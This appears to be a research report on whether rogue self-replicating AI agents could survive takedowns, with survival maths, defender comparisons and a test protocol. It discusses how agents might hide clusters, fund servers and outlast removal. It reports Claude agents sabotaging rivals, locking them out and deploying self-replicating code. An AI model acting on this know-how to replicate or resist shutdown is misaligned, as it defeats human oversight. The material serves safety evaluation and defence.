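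Another option is to shut down the internet. A government could try to take control of the companies that carry most long-distance traffic, disable the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, or disconnect the main cables and exchange points. Vermeer considers the name servers the most manageable target. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the central ones are headquartered in the United States, but other computers keep copies of the records, and software can do without names if it knows the numerical addresses. Any of these measures would at best contain the agent. People would still have to remove it and coordinate that work without the internet.

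The remaining option is to release other AI programs. Some would occupy the computing power that the agent needs, while others would search for its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options but highly speculative, since a program capable enough to win might itself be hard to control. One advantage is that the defenders could run their programs in whole data centres, while the rogue agent would have to gather computing power from scattered devices.

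Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and that planning with other countries before a crisis is essential. The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer says would probably be better wherever defenders can identify specific targets. The conclusion about reliability therefore applies to an agent that is already everywhere, not to every rogue agent. No test has shown that an agent can spread that far.

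### How an AI agent would differ from a botnet

Mirai and Emotet could run unnoticed on ordinary devices because they needed very little computing power. A capable AI model needs far more, and its large files and heavy use of processors and electricity are easier to notice. Far fewer machines can run one, so a defender has fewer places to search. An agent should therefore be easier to find than the networks in the takedown studies, at least until much smaller models can do the same work.

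An AI agent could be harder to remove than botnets such as Mirai and Emotet. Mirai's code did the same thing on every device, so researchers could recognise it anywhere by one signature in its traffic. An agent could change its methods after a failed attempt, and two copies might not behave alike. The computers Emotet infected depended on central servers that the police could seize. Copies of an agent with their own weights need no such servers, so defenders may have no channel through which to remove them all.

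The takedown figures therefore don't transfer directly to AI agents. The time from report to removal probably transfers best, because it depends mainly on how companies handle complaints. The time before anyone reports a problem could be much shorter for an agent that overloads a company's servers, or much longer for one that pays for its own servers. How often an agent returns after a takedown depends on how well it learns from being caught, which studies of phishing sites and botnets can't measure.

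### Whether hidden clusters could be shut down

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, METR, November 2024) argues that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down rogue agents running on many stealthy clusters, which are groups of computers whose real use outsiders can't easily discover.

On this argument, the agents could survive without winning a single confrontation, because the authorities would have to find every cluster to end the lineage. Each discovery might involve a different company, country and legal process. If the agents pay a cluster's bills and nobody complains about it, its provider has no reason to look, and many legitimate customers also run AI models around the clock. The takedown studies support part of this argument, since even simple targets that couldn't plan left survivors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further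 in September 2026 and warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a "persistent botnet".

The opposing view is that buying computing power is the agents' weak point. Agents have to obtain a cluster before they can hide it, and the necessary processors are expensive and come from a small number of manufacturers and large sellers. The agents need a steady income to pay for them. If they earn it through crime, their victims complain and investigators can follow the money. Honest work requires customers, bank accounts and contracts, all of which someone can cut off, and it leaves more traces the more of it they do. Authorities could also put pressure on payment companies and chip sellers without knowing where any cluster is, and each cluster they did find would be expensive to replace.

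Both arguments are plausible, partly because they concern different goals. METR's is more convincing if the goal is to shut down every copy of the agents, and the argument about buying power is more convincing if the goal is to limit their number and their money. Neither side can cite a trial, and the outcome would depend heavily on how much hardware the agents could get without paying.

Limiting the damage from rogue agents can take much less time than eliminating them, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that the agents run 100 clusters, the authorities find and close 2% of them each day, and each cluster earns enough to set up a new one every 50 days. The number of clusters then stays roughly constant. If tighter controls on buying processors double the time needed to set up a new cluster to 100 days, the number shrinks by about 1% a day. It halves in about ten weeks but takes about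 15 months to fall to a single cluster. A government that wanted to limit the damage could therefore call the controls a success within a few months, even though some agents would still be running a year later.

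## Measuring survival, with a worked example

In the last example, limiting the number of rogue clusters took far less time than eliminating them, so the authorities' success depended on the measure used. A tester who includes a defender in a trial should therefore choose the measures before the first run. The report should include at least the time until the defender removed the last copy, the share of lineages still alive on a fixed date, and the resources the defender used and damage it caused to everyone else in order to succeed.

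### What to report

The time until the last copy is gone depends on when the clock starts. Timing from the agent's first copy includes the time the defender took to notice anything, while timing from the alert covers only the removal. A tester can easily record both. The median is a better summary than the average, because the lifetime of a lineage that outlasts the test is unknown. If more than half of the lineages outlast the test, the median is unknown too, and the share alive on the final day becomes the main result.

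Tests also need a rule for what counts as a living copy. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical model of how agent populations grow, counts only active systems that can help add more. A transferred weights file or a restarted machine doesn't count by itself, and a controller with several subagents counts as one if they act as one system. This prevents inflated totals, but it is slightly too strict for measuring survival, since a weights file and a start-up script left on a disk could restart a lineage after its last active copy had stopped. Testers should list such dormant copies separately and keep watching after the lineage appears to have ended, as the researchers in the Mirai quarantine trial did.

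Lineages that last equally long can do very different amounts of harm. One hidden copy that runs for a year adds up to 365 copy-days, while 2,048 copies that run for a week add up to 14,336. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) uses a similar running total to measure the burden of unauthorised copies over their whole existence. Copy-days take almost no effort to record, and they show whether a defender who never found the last copy at least kept the lineage small.

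A defender who may switch off every computer will always win, so a removal time means little without a measure of the effort and disruption involved. Suppose ten copies of the agent are running among 50,000 legitimate jobs, and the defender's detector flags 90% of the copies and 1% of the legitimate jobs. Stopping everything it flags would end nine copies and about 500 legitimate jobs, and leave one copy running. The tester should report the staff hours and computing the defender used, how many legitimate jobs or customers it cut off, and for how long. It would be better still to repeat the trial with different limits on disruption, so that a developer can see how much it has to accept to bring survival below a given level.

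### Runs that end while copies are still running

Palisade stopped its four-machine chain after the third copy, which Air and colleagues describe as fully operational and able to attack further targets. The lineage lasted at least 2 hours and 41 minutes, but its full survival time is unknown. Statisticians call such a run censored. Medical researchers usually handle patients who are still alive when a trial ends with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which also works for lineages.

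The method counts each run for as long as somebody was watching it. Whenever the defender removes a lineage, the tester multiplies the estimated share alive by the fraction of watched lineages that survived that moment. A run that ends early for another reason drops out of the count without lowering the estimate. The example below is an invented test of ten lineages, planned to last 30 days.

| Day | Event | Lineages watched just before | Estimated share alive afterwards |
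|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Defender removes one | 10 | 90% |
| 3 | Defender removes one | 9 | 80% |
| 5 | Defender removes one | 8 | 70% |
| 6 | Test equipment fails, copies still running | 7 | 70% |
| 8 | Defender removes one | 6 | 58% |
| 10 | Tester needs the machines back, copies still running | 5 | 58% |
| 13 | Defender removes one | 4 | 44% |
| 30 | Planned end of three runs, copies still running | 3 | 44% |

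About 44% of lineages would survive 30 days on this estimate, and the median lifetime is 13 days. Counting the two interrupted runs as removals would instead give 30% survival, and counting them as survivors would give 50%. Averaging only the five completed removals would be the worst mistake, because it gives a lifetime of 6.2 days even though three of the ten lineages lasted at least 30.

The estimate assumes that runs end early for reasons unrelated to how well the lineage was doing. Equipment failures usually meet this condition, but safety stops don't. If the tester ends a run because the copies are multiplying too fast, that lineage was probably among the most likely to survive, so the method will underestimate survival. The tester should then report the number of stopped runs and give a range for survival, counting those runs once as survivors and once as removals.

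### When copying outpaces removal

A tester who knows how fast an agent copies itself and how fast the defender removes copies can estimate survival without waiting for the last copy to stop. The simplest criterion comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, which considers agents that earn money, rent their own servers and treat every server as disposable. Persistence becomes practical for such agents, the paper argues, when the spawn rate exceeds the takedown rate:

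b > d

Here b and d are continuous daily rates per copy, so d = 0.25 means that about 22% of existing copies will be gone a day later.

The criterion concerns what happens on average, and a lineage that starts with one copy can easily have bad luck. Call the chance that it dies out x. The next thing to happen to the copy is either its removal, with probability d ÷ (b + d), or the birth of a second copy, with probability b ÷ (b + d). In the second case, both copies' descendants have to die out, which has a chance of x² if they are independent:

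x = d ÷ (b + d) + [b ÷ (b + d)] × x²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and d ÷ b, and the smaller one is correct. For a lineage that starts with n independent copies, the result is:

chance of dying out = (d ÷ b)ⁿ if b > d, and 1 otherwise

Suppose that, on average, each copy makes a new one every two days (b = 0.5) and lasts four days (d = 0.25). A lineage then has a 50% chance of dying out if it has one copy, and a 3% chance if it has five. A defender who finds the agent before it has copied itself therefore has a fair chance of eliminating it, but one who finds it a few days later has a poor chance.

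With these rates, 28% of single-copy lineages die out within two days, 45% within a week and 49% within two weeks. A two-week trial would therefore record nearly all the lineages that ever die out. When b and d are equal, every lineage eventually dies out, but this can take a very long time. The 100 clusters in the last section, each replaced every 50 days and closed at 2% a day, would take about 20 years to reach a 50% chance of having all disappeared. The share alive on a stated date is therefore a more useful measure than whether extinction is certain.

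### Why independence misleads

The 3% figure for five copies holds only if nothing can remove several of them at once. A provider can do so by closing an account, and a developer can do so by cancelling a key. *Markov branching processes with disasters* (Hermann and Pfaffelhuber, 2018) analyzes how such events affect a growing population, with floods, chemotherapy and antibiotics as motivating examples. In its model, disasters arrive at random, and each individual has the same chance of surviving a given disaster.

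Applied to an agent, c is the number of common-cause takedowns per day and q is the share of copies that each one removes. A lineage has some chance of surviving in the long run only if:

b − d + c × ln(1 − q) > 0

The logarithm appears because growth and takedowns both multiply the number of copies. If b − d is still 0.25 and a common-cause takedown arrives every ten days on average (c = 0.1), a lineage grows about twelvefold in ten days. A takedown that removes 90% of the copies then leaves it about 1.2 times as large as it was at the start of the cycle, while one that removes 95% leaves it about 0.6 times as large. In the formula, the sum is +0.02 at q = 0.90, −0.05 at q = 0.95, and zero at about q = 0.92.

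The next table gives the chance of long-run survival. The second and third rows have the same average removal, but in the second row copies are removed independently, so the difference between the two rows comes entirely from copies being lost together in the third.

| Takedowns, with b = 0.5 | Starting with one copy | Starting with five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent only, d = 0.25 | 50% | 97% |
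| Independent only, d = 0.34 | 32% | 85% |
| d = 0.25, plus a common-cause takedown of 90% every ten days on average | 4% | 11% |
| d = 0.25, plus a common-cause takedown of 95% every ten days on average | 0% | 0% |

A tester who measured the average removal rate correctly but assumed independence would give five copies an 85% chance of survival when their real chance was 11%. Extra copies also help far less than the independent formula implies. If all the copies share one account, q is 100%, and no spawn rate is high enough for them to survive.

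In the last row of the table, every lineage dies out, yet the average number of copies grows by about 17% a day. This happens because a few lineages, by chance, go a long time without a common-cause takedown and become enormous, which raises the average even though most lineages have already vanished. About one in twenty 30-day periods contains no such takedown, and the expected growth over that time is about 1,800-fold. If the takedowns came at fixed ten-day intervals, there would be no long gaps and the average would shrink too. A script that periodically scales down the agent's services, like the one Liu and colleagues used, could therefore give different results from a defender who strikes irregularly with the same average strength. In either case, the mean number of copies across runs is the wrong headline figure.

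Even here, with q = 0.95, in the long run the chance that a lineage is still alive halves only about every 480 days, so the rare lineage that survives its first months could last for years.

Short trials are especially unreliable when common-cause takedowns matter. If one arrives every ten days on average, about half of all week-long trials will contain none. Those trials would reproduce the optimistic first row of the table, and the tester couldn't detect the error from the data.

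### Trying the criterion on rough real figures

Nobody has measured b and d for the same agent, but two published sets of figures allow a rough comparison. When La Nouvelle Tribune reported Anthropic's warning about slow replicators on household devices, it offered the quarantine of Mirai infections as a reason for hope. Quarantine by an internet provider had cleared 92% of them in 14 days, against 74% with no notice to the customer. At a constant rate, these figures become:

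d = −ln(1 − 0.92) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.18 a day with quarantine

d = −ln(1 − 0.74) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.10 a day without notice

Against quarantine, a lineage stays the same size on average if each copy makes a new one about every 133 hours (five and a half days). Anthropic estimated that set-up on cheap television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for a small Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger Gemma model, so the larger model could be faster or slower than this threshold. If replication involved only set-up, the chances would be as follows.

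| Hours per new copy | Spawn rate per day | Chance that one copy's lineage dies out, with quarantine | The same, without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.86 | 21% | 11% |
| 51 | 0.47 | 38% | 20% |
| 71 | 0.34 | 53% | 28% |
| 150 | 0.16 | 100% | 60% |

The slowest agent in the table would certainly die out against a provider that quarantines its customers, but would have a 40% chance of surviving against one that does nothing.

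Faster hardware makes much more difference than the choice of model. Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes per copy, or roughly 27 copies a day if every copy could keep up that speed. A defender who needs days to remove a machine would hardly affect such a lineage until it ran short of targets. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides a figure in between. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm reached an average of 20.4 machines on a network of 33, or about 0.43 new copies per copy per day, more than twice the quarantine rate. This rate overstates what the worm could do elsewhere, because the researchers had given every machine a known weakness and nobody was removing copies. It may also understate the early speed, since the worm was running out of machines by the end. Many of the infected machines were too weak to run a model and sent their queries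 to stronger ones, so some of them wouldn't count as separate copies by Crawley and Tanaka's definition.

### What could overturn the estimate

Setting up is only one part of replication. The agent also has to find a suitable machine, get access to it and move the files, and many attempts fail. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones, and the first four came before the agent had touched a model file. Failures lower the spawn rate directly:

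spawn rate = chance that an attempt succeeds × copies made per success ÷ length of an attempt

If each success produces one copy, an agent that needs 71 hours per attempt would have to succeed at least 53% of the time to make copies as fast as quarantine removes them. An agent that needs 28 hours would have to succeed at least 21% of the time. The best small model in Palisade's test succeeded in 33% of its runs against easy targets, so the faster agent might succeed often enough, but the slower one probably wouldn't.

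The larger model's position is worse than it appears in the table, because Anthropic spread it over 15 boxes, each holding two of its layers. Losing any one box would break the model unless the agent kept spares. If the boxes stood in different homes and the provider cleared each at a rate of 0.18 a day, a copy would lose its first box after about nine hours on average, long before it could set up another copy, so a defender would need very little effort to stop it. This seems to me the most serious objection to the estimate for large models on small devices, though it doesn't apply to a model that fits on one machine.

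Other assumptions favour the defender. The 92% figure comes from only 40 customers, and the true share could plausibly be as low as about 80% or as high as 98%, which would put the break-even point at nearly nine days per copy or three and a half. The rate also fell over time, from about 0.42 a day to less than 0.05, as quarantine had cleared 88% of the infections by the fifth day but only another 4% by the fourteenth. The later rate is based on only about two customers, but it fits the phishing data, in which a minority of sites lasted far longer than the rest. If an agent's copies end up mostly on the machines that take longest to clear, one new copy every three weeks would be enough to sustain the lineage. A provider that knew about only a tenth of the infections, as in the trial, would achieve an overall rate of only about 0.10 a day.

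Numbers can change the rates themselves. The formulas assume that each copy works alone, while Crawley and Tanaka let copies share discoveries and work together on each attempt to add more. The chance that an attempt by N copies succeeds is then:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N ÷ N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate that a tester measured with N₀ copies, and β is the gain from collaboration. In the worked example, β is 0.035, and 16 copies succeed 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to keep up with losses. The population shrinks if it starts with 16 copies and grows if it starts with more than about 463. A laboratory that tested only 16 copies would see the population die out every time, and would be wrong to expect the same of 500.

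That threshold is very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this task. Doubling β lowers the threshold to about 86 copies, and halving it raises the threshold to more than 13,000. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and don't claim that any present population is near a threshold. They also hold the share of copies lost constant, although a large population is probably easier to notice and will eventually run out of machines. Still, they give sound advice to measure how the success rate changes with the number of copies before relying on a small test.

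Even without a defender, growth could stop when targets run out, though perhaps not soon. La Nouvelle Tribune mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, two million would hold about 133,000 copies of the larger model.

Finally, the copies may not all descend from one another. In Anthropic's network trial, a single outside server directed the spread, so copies would arrive at a rate set by that server and not by their own number. According to *Immigration Processes with Binomial Catastrophes and Random Survival Parameters* (2026), a population that grows at a fixed total rate always falls to zero under repeated common-cause losses, however fast the newcomers arrive. But the server could then start again. Cadotte makes the same point about a developer whose legitimate agents occasionally produce unauthorised copies.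 Each unauthorised lineage can be certain to die out while the total keeps rising, because an expanding legitimate population supplies new ones. Even a steady supply has this effect on a smaller scale:

average number of copies = new arrivals per day ÷ (d − b)

With three arrivals a day, b = 0.1 and d = 0.2, about 30 unauthorised copies would be running at any time, even though every lineage eventually dies out. A test that follows one lineage to its end would show a complete success for the defender. Cadotte also constructs a case in which two sets of reproductive rules would each end the population if used alone, but alternating between them doubles it every generation. The case is artificial, but it is a reason to test a defender's measures in the order the defender would use them.

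### How many runs are enough

Suppose that a tester runs 20 trials and the defender removes every lineage. The true survival rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit after n runs with no survivors is:

highest plausible survival rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

| Runs, all without survivors | Highest true survival rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
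| 299 | 1% |

A tester therefore needs 59 runs without a survivor to claim that fewer than one lineage in 20 survives. If one lineage does survive, the tester needs 93 runs. Even a low limit on the survival rate may not be reassuring if the agent gets several chances. With a true survival rate of 14%, ten separate escapes would give a 78% chance that at least one lineage survives, and at 5% the chance would still be 40%.

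In Palisade's copying tests, GPT-5 produced no working copies in the 47 runs where it didn't refuse, and GPT-5.1 produced none in 85. These results put upper limits of about 6% and 3.5% on the models' true success rates. GPT-5.4 reached 33% four months after GPT-5.1, so neither limit would have worked as a forecast.

A single survivor is enough to prove that survival is possible under the conditions of the trial, but not to establish how often it happens. One survivor in 20 runs is compatible with any true survival rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

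The sample size in these calculations is the number of lineages. A run with 10,000 copies is still one observation of whether a lineage survives, since one closed account might have ended them all. Large runs help estimate b and d, because every new copy and every removal adds information, but they help much less with c. In 20 week-long runs with a common-cause takedown every ten days on average, a tester would see about 14 such takedowns, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.055 to 0.168 a day. With b − d = 0.25 and q = 0.90, the sum that decides long-run survival would then lie between +0.12 and −0.14, so after 140 days of trials the tester still couldn't say whether the lineage would die out.

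## Designing a test with a live defender

A script can act as the defender in hundreds of runs, while a team of security engineers may have time for only two or three. A more realistic defender therefore allows fewer runs, which makes the estimate of the survival rate less precise. A tester who wants both realism and precision can combine designs, for instance by timing how fast people remove copies of the agent in a few trials, then running many more with a script that removes them at the same speed.

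### A scripted remover

The simplest defender is a program that removes copies of the agent and whose strength the tester can set. The script in the Shanghai laboratory's test had one fixed behaviour. In an adjustable version, the tester could change how often the script looks for copies, what share it recognises, how long it waits before acting and how many copies it removes at a time. The tester can then raise the strength in steps, from a level at which nearly all lineages survive to one at which nearly all die out. The strength at which half the lineages survive is a convenient measure for comparing models, because every model faces the same defender.

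A scripted defender can detect only what its author anticipated, and an agent may work out when the script will act. An agent that fails against a weak script is probably not robust, but people who investigate might still quickly shut down an agent that survives a strong one.

Scripts also look better than they are if the tester counts only removals. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) compared several defenders on a closed network of 37 virtual machines with simulated office workers. An automated attacker tried to break into the machines for two hours, and the defender could switch a machine off or cut it off from the rest of the network. A script with fixed rules blocked the attacker effectively, but it reacted to every alert and so disrupted a lot of legitimate work. A program that had learned its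 strategy in a simulator also stopped the attack, with a lower total penalty. Five people experienced in reading logs had the lowest penalties because they were better at recognising false alarms.

### An AI defender

A language model can read logs, form a theory about what is happening and change its approach when the theory fails, and it is cheap enough to use many times. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on a company's own hardware. On two of the networks, the attacker had an hour to capture "flags", marker files on the target machines. On the other two, the researchers counted the machines it took over.

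| Network | Defender | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | An agent on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | An agent on every machine, or one agent with access to all | 6 of 6 flags | None |
| 30 machines | An agent on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags |
| 30 machines | An agent on every machine, or one agent with access to all | 20 of 30 flags | None |
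| One company | Opus 4.6 | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min |
| One company | alias2-mini | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in 6 h 53 min |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in 4 h 39 min |

How many machines the defender could access mattered more than whether there was a defender. An agent guarding one of 30 machines changed almost nothing, while one with access to all 30 kept every flag safe for $1.31 in model fees. At that price, running the defender 100 times would cost about $130.

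The zeros in the last two rows are less impressive than they look. The attacker needed five sessions to take over the two organisations when nobody opposed it, but it had only one session against each defender. In its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes, it took over just three machines. Over the same amount of time, the defenders may therefore have reduced its success only from three machines to none. Each defended exercise on these two networks also ran only once per model, so chance could explain part of the difference.

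The definition of a successful defence can change the result even more than the defender does. In *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), AI teams attacked each other's machines while defending their own in 23 matches of 15 minutes. The defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases. That figure fell to 23.9% when their service also had to stay fully available, and to 15.2% when there also had to be no intrusion. The limit on how much disruption a defender may cause could matter just as much in a survival test.

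All these exercises begin with an intruder outside, and the defender's main job is to keep it out. In a survival test, the agent is already running and the defender has to find every copy. *SecRespond* (2026) comes closer to this, as it has AI agents investigate ten cloud machines after attacks that included steps to stay on the machine. The investigators work from a frozen copy of each disk, so nothing reacts to them. A tester could still use a benchmark like this to screen defenders, because one that can't find what an intruder left on a frozen disk is unlikely to find an agent that moves.

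Some benchmarks have begun to include defences. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) contains eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks have decoys, protective software or an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks, but this figure combines defended and undefended networks, so it doesn't show how much the defences mattered. The AI systems also set off decoys, and their results varied between runs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. It is building harder evaluations with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

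### When Claude agents fought over one machine

AI agents can also end up opposing one another without being told to fight. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents running the same Claude model had to rewrite a program on a shared machine. The researchers gave each agent a different target language and told none of them about the others. They watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

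Every model soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, in some cases with self-replicating programs and code disguised as a rival's. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent took away the others' access to the machine. Other episodes ended when all but one agent gave up or all three agreed to a truce, and some conflicts were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace.

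The agents did compete over which software would keep running, but this is weak evidence about whether an agent could survive a shutdown. They had similar abilities and shared one machine, and none had the job of removing every trace of another. Anthropic reports how each conflict ended, but not how long each agent's programs lasted.

The truces are the most useful result for a test designer, because they show that an AI defender might negotiate with the agent it is supposed to remove and agree to leave a copy running. The tester should save every message between the two and decide beforehand that a truce that leaves a copy running counts as survival.

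The same study found that agents built on one model make very similar choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project the same name. Identical defending agents might therefore all overlook the same machine, though they might also be good at guessing where an agent built on the same model would go. Testing with defenders built on at least two different models would show how much this similarity matters. The defending agents should also share their notes. Dynatrace (2026), a monitoring company that took part in a NATO-run exercise, describes an experiment in which each defending agent discovered the same flaw separately, when sharing information could have sped up the work.

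### A human team on a closed network

Human defenders can phone a colleague, question an odd invoice or decide to rebuild a whole system from scratch. The best recent evidence on how they compare with AI defenders comes from US student competitions in which teams protect a company network against professional hackers. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026), an account by one of the hackers, describes a regional final in March 2026 where a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents defended the same systems and received the same tasks as the student teams.

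Anthropic entered another AI team in the national final that April. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the team had up to 32 agents and little human help, while each of the ten student teams had eight members. The AI team finished seventh of 11. If that ranking is a fair guide to defensive skill, a survival test with an AI defender of that generation would have made agents look harder to remove than they were. Newer models may have caught up with the better student teams.

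A survival test would need to reverse the roles in these competitions. The attackers were people, many of them directing AI agents, so the results don't show how long an agent working alone would last. A tester would have to put the agent inside the network and have a human team try to remove it. This could show whether the agent survives people who investigate and coordinate, which a scripted test can't show.

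A test with a live defender may be too expensive to repeat often, which would leave the survival rate very uncertain. If five people work on each run for three eight-hour days at $60 an hour, one run costs $7,200 and 20 runs cost $144,000. A tester who can afford only three runs and sees no survivors still can't exclude a survival rate of 63% at 95% confidence. Adding defenders to a run doesn't add observations. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes an exercise with more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, but releasing one agent lineage into it would still provide only one observation.

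### Drills with real companies, and exercises on paper

A drill can measure how long a real cloud provider takes to answer a report on a Sunday night, which a test on a closed network can't. The tester would need to replace the agent with a harmless program that contains no AI and can't copy itself. This stand-in would keep a processor busy and send a regular signal, so that the tester knows when it stops. The tester would rent accounts at several providers with the agreement of a few senior people at each, place a stand-in on every account, and report one of the stand-ins through the normal channel. The staff who handle the report wouldn't know the date of the drill.

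Such a drill would measure the time from report to removal, and show whether the provider looks for related accounts and warns its competitors. It would also show how many stand-ins someone notices without a report. A scripted remover needs these results as settings. The drill doesn't include the agent's reactions, so it can't produce a survival rate. It also tests only providers that agreed to take part, which are probably better prepared than the rest.

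In a table-top exercise, people talk through a crisis without running any software. Like RAND's crisis game, it can reveal that nobody knows who may order a shutdown, or that two organisations each expect the other to act. As in that game, the organisers decide whether the agent survives, so that result is not a finding. A table-top exercise is worth doing before a drill because it takes only a few hours of senior people's time and can expose missing phone numbers and legal doubts.

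### Choices to make before the first run

To measure ability, the tester should tell the agent plainly that it must keep a copy running and that somebody will try to remove it. An agent given only an ordinary job might let all its copies be removed because it saw no reason to resist. Instructions don't guarantee good performance. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it caused thousands of alerts, and they think their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a quieter attacker. A report should therefore include how many alerts the agent caused.

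The agent's starting resources can also decide the outcome. An agent that starts with five copies on unrelated accounts doesn't have to do some of the hardest work. The tester should state how many copies, accounts and machines the agent starts with, how much money it has, and how many other machines on the network could run the model.

Defenders in recent exercises have usually had a head start. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which pits AI attackers against AI defenders, the defender begins work 30 minutes before the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their defender the same advantage on the company networks, and consider it critical to Opus 4.6's success in defending the two organisations. A survival test should do the reverse, starting the agent first and giving the defender its first alert at a stated time. *Synthetic APTs* also records the time from the attacker's first observable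 action to the defender's first detection, and a survival test can use the same measure. A few runs should contain no agent, so that the defender can't assume there is something to find.

Real defenders learn from each incident, but if a test's defender learns between runs, the results are no longer independent. In *RvB* (2026), an attacking agent reports the flaws it has exploited, and a defending agent uses the report to repair the program before the next round. Twenty runs of this kind form one series of related events, and an average survival rate would hide the defender's improvement. It is better to erase the defender's memory between the main runs, then run a separate series in which it keeps its notes. The agent's memory should be handled the same way.

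A test's time limit needs a reason. Nyberg and colleagues chose two hours because their attacker needed about that long when unopposed. Under such a limit, a long enough delay counts as a successful defence. On the six-machine network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, one Opus 4.6 defender delayed the first captured flag from 29 to 53 minutes. With a 50-minute limit, the defence would have looked perfect, although the attacker captured four flags within the hour. In a survival test, a short limit favours the agent instead, because the defender may run out of time to shut it down.

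Two comparison groups make the results easier to interpret. One is a harmless replicator that follows fixed rules, as ordinary malware does, and faces the same defender. If it lasts as long as the agent, the agent's survival isn't due to its intelligence. The other is a group of human experts who try to keep a program running with the same tools and resources. If they fail too, the agent's failure against that defender reveals little about the agent. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) offers a model for this second comparison. Ten professionals and several AI agents searched the same university network of about 8,000 machines for flaws, and the best agent outperformed nine of the ten people.

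### Keeping the test safe

An agent in a survival test has a reason to resist the tester as well as the defender, because either could shut down its last copy. The tester's controls therefore have to work even if the defender loses completely. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends placing the sandbox inside an outer boundary. The tester can relax some safeguards within the sandbox to see what the agent does, while the controls at the outer boundary stay on. Neither the agent nor any AI system that helps run the test should be able to change the outer controls, so an AI defender belongs inside the sandbox with the agent.

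The agent should never handle real weights. It can copy a dummy file of the right apparent size while the real model runs on a separate server outside the sandbox. A gateway accepts questions for that server only from copies that have the complete dummy file and a working scaffold. Copying then takes as much effort as it would in reality, but a copy that left the network would have no real weights.

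The sandbox should have no route to outside networks, since models have reached real systems during tests at both AISI and Anthropic. Before every series of runs, the tester should try to reach the internet from inside it. The agent and the defender need separate machines. In an early run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker and defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions.

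The gateway also serves as a stop control that the agent can't reach, because closing it cuts every copy off from the model at once. But programs that the copies have already started would keep running. Lu proposes keeping a protected record of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules. To stop the test, a controller uses the record to cancel this work, switch off schedules and withdraw permissions. An agent might have set up a task that begins when the agent's signal stops, so the controller has to disable that task before it stops the agent.

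A separate program, which Lu calls an independent verifier, then checks that no processes, pending tasks or access rights remain. An urgent stop shouldn't wait for this check. In a survival test, the tester also needs the verifier to confirm that the defender removed the last copy.

Lu also advises one-way monitoring, in which the monitor records everything but sends nothing back to the agent. A survival test should keep these records from the defender too, or the defender will have far better information than a real one would. Lu would let an anticipated failure continue inside a safe environment so that evaluators can see what follows. The test would stop at once if the activity could affect real systems, exceeded agreed limits or became impossible to monitor properly. For a survival test, those limits should include a maximum number of copies. Before using a capable agent, the tester should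 rehearse the whole shutdown with the harmless replicator.

### A sample protocol with 60 runs

Suppose a tester wants to know how well one agent survives three defenders. The closed network imitates three cloud companies, with 60 machines and 200 legitimate jobs for simulated customers. Only 12 of the machines can run the model. The agent starts with one copy, one account and $500 in simulated money. The tester instructs it to keep at least one copy running for 14 days despite attempts to remove it.

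The simulation assigns each action a realistic duration and skips periods when nobody is active. To limit the cost, each copy may work for one hour per simulated day, so a run takes about 14 real hours. With ten networks in parallel, 60 runs take three and a half days. The results apply to an agent that works at this pace, and one that worked around the clock might do better.

- The **low** defender is a script that checks once a day for unpaid bills and complaints, and closes the account concerned.
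- The **medium** defender is an AI agent that receives an alert about one copy on day 3. It can read the logs of one company and disconnect that company's machines.
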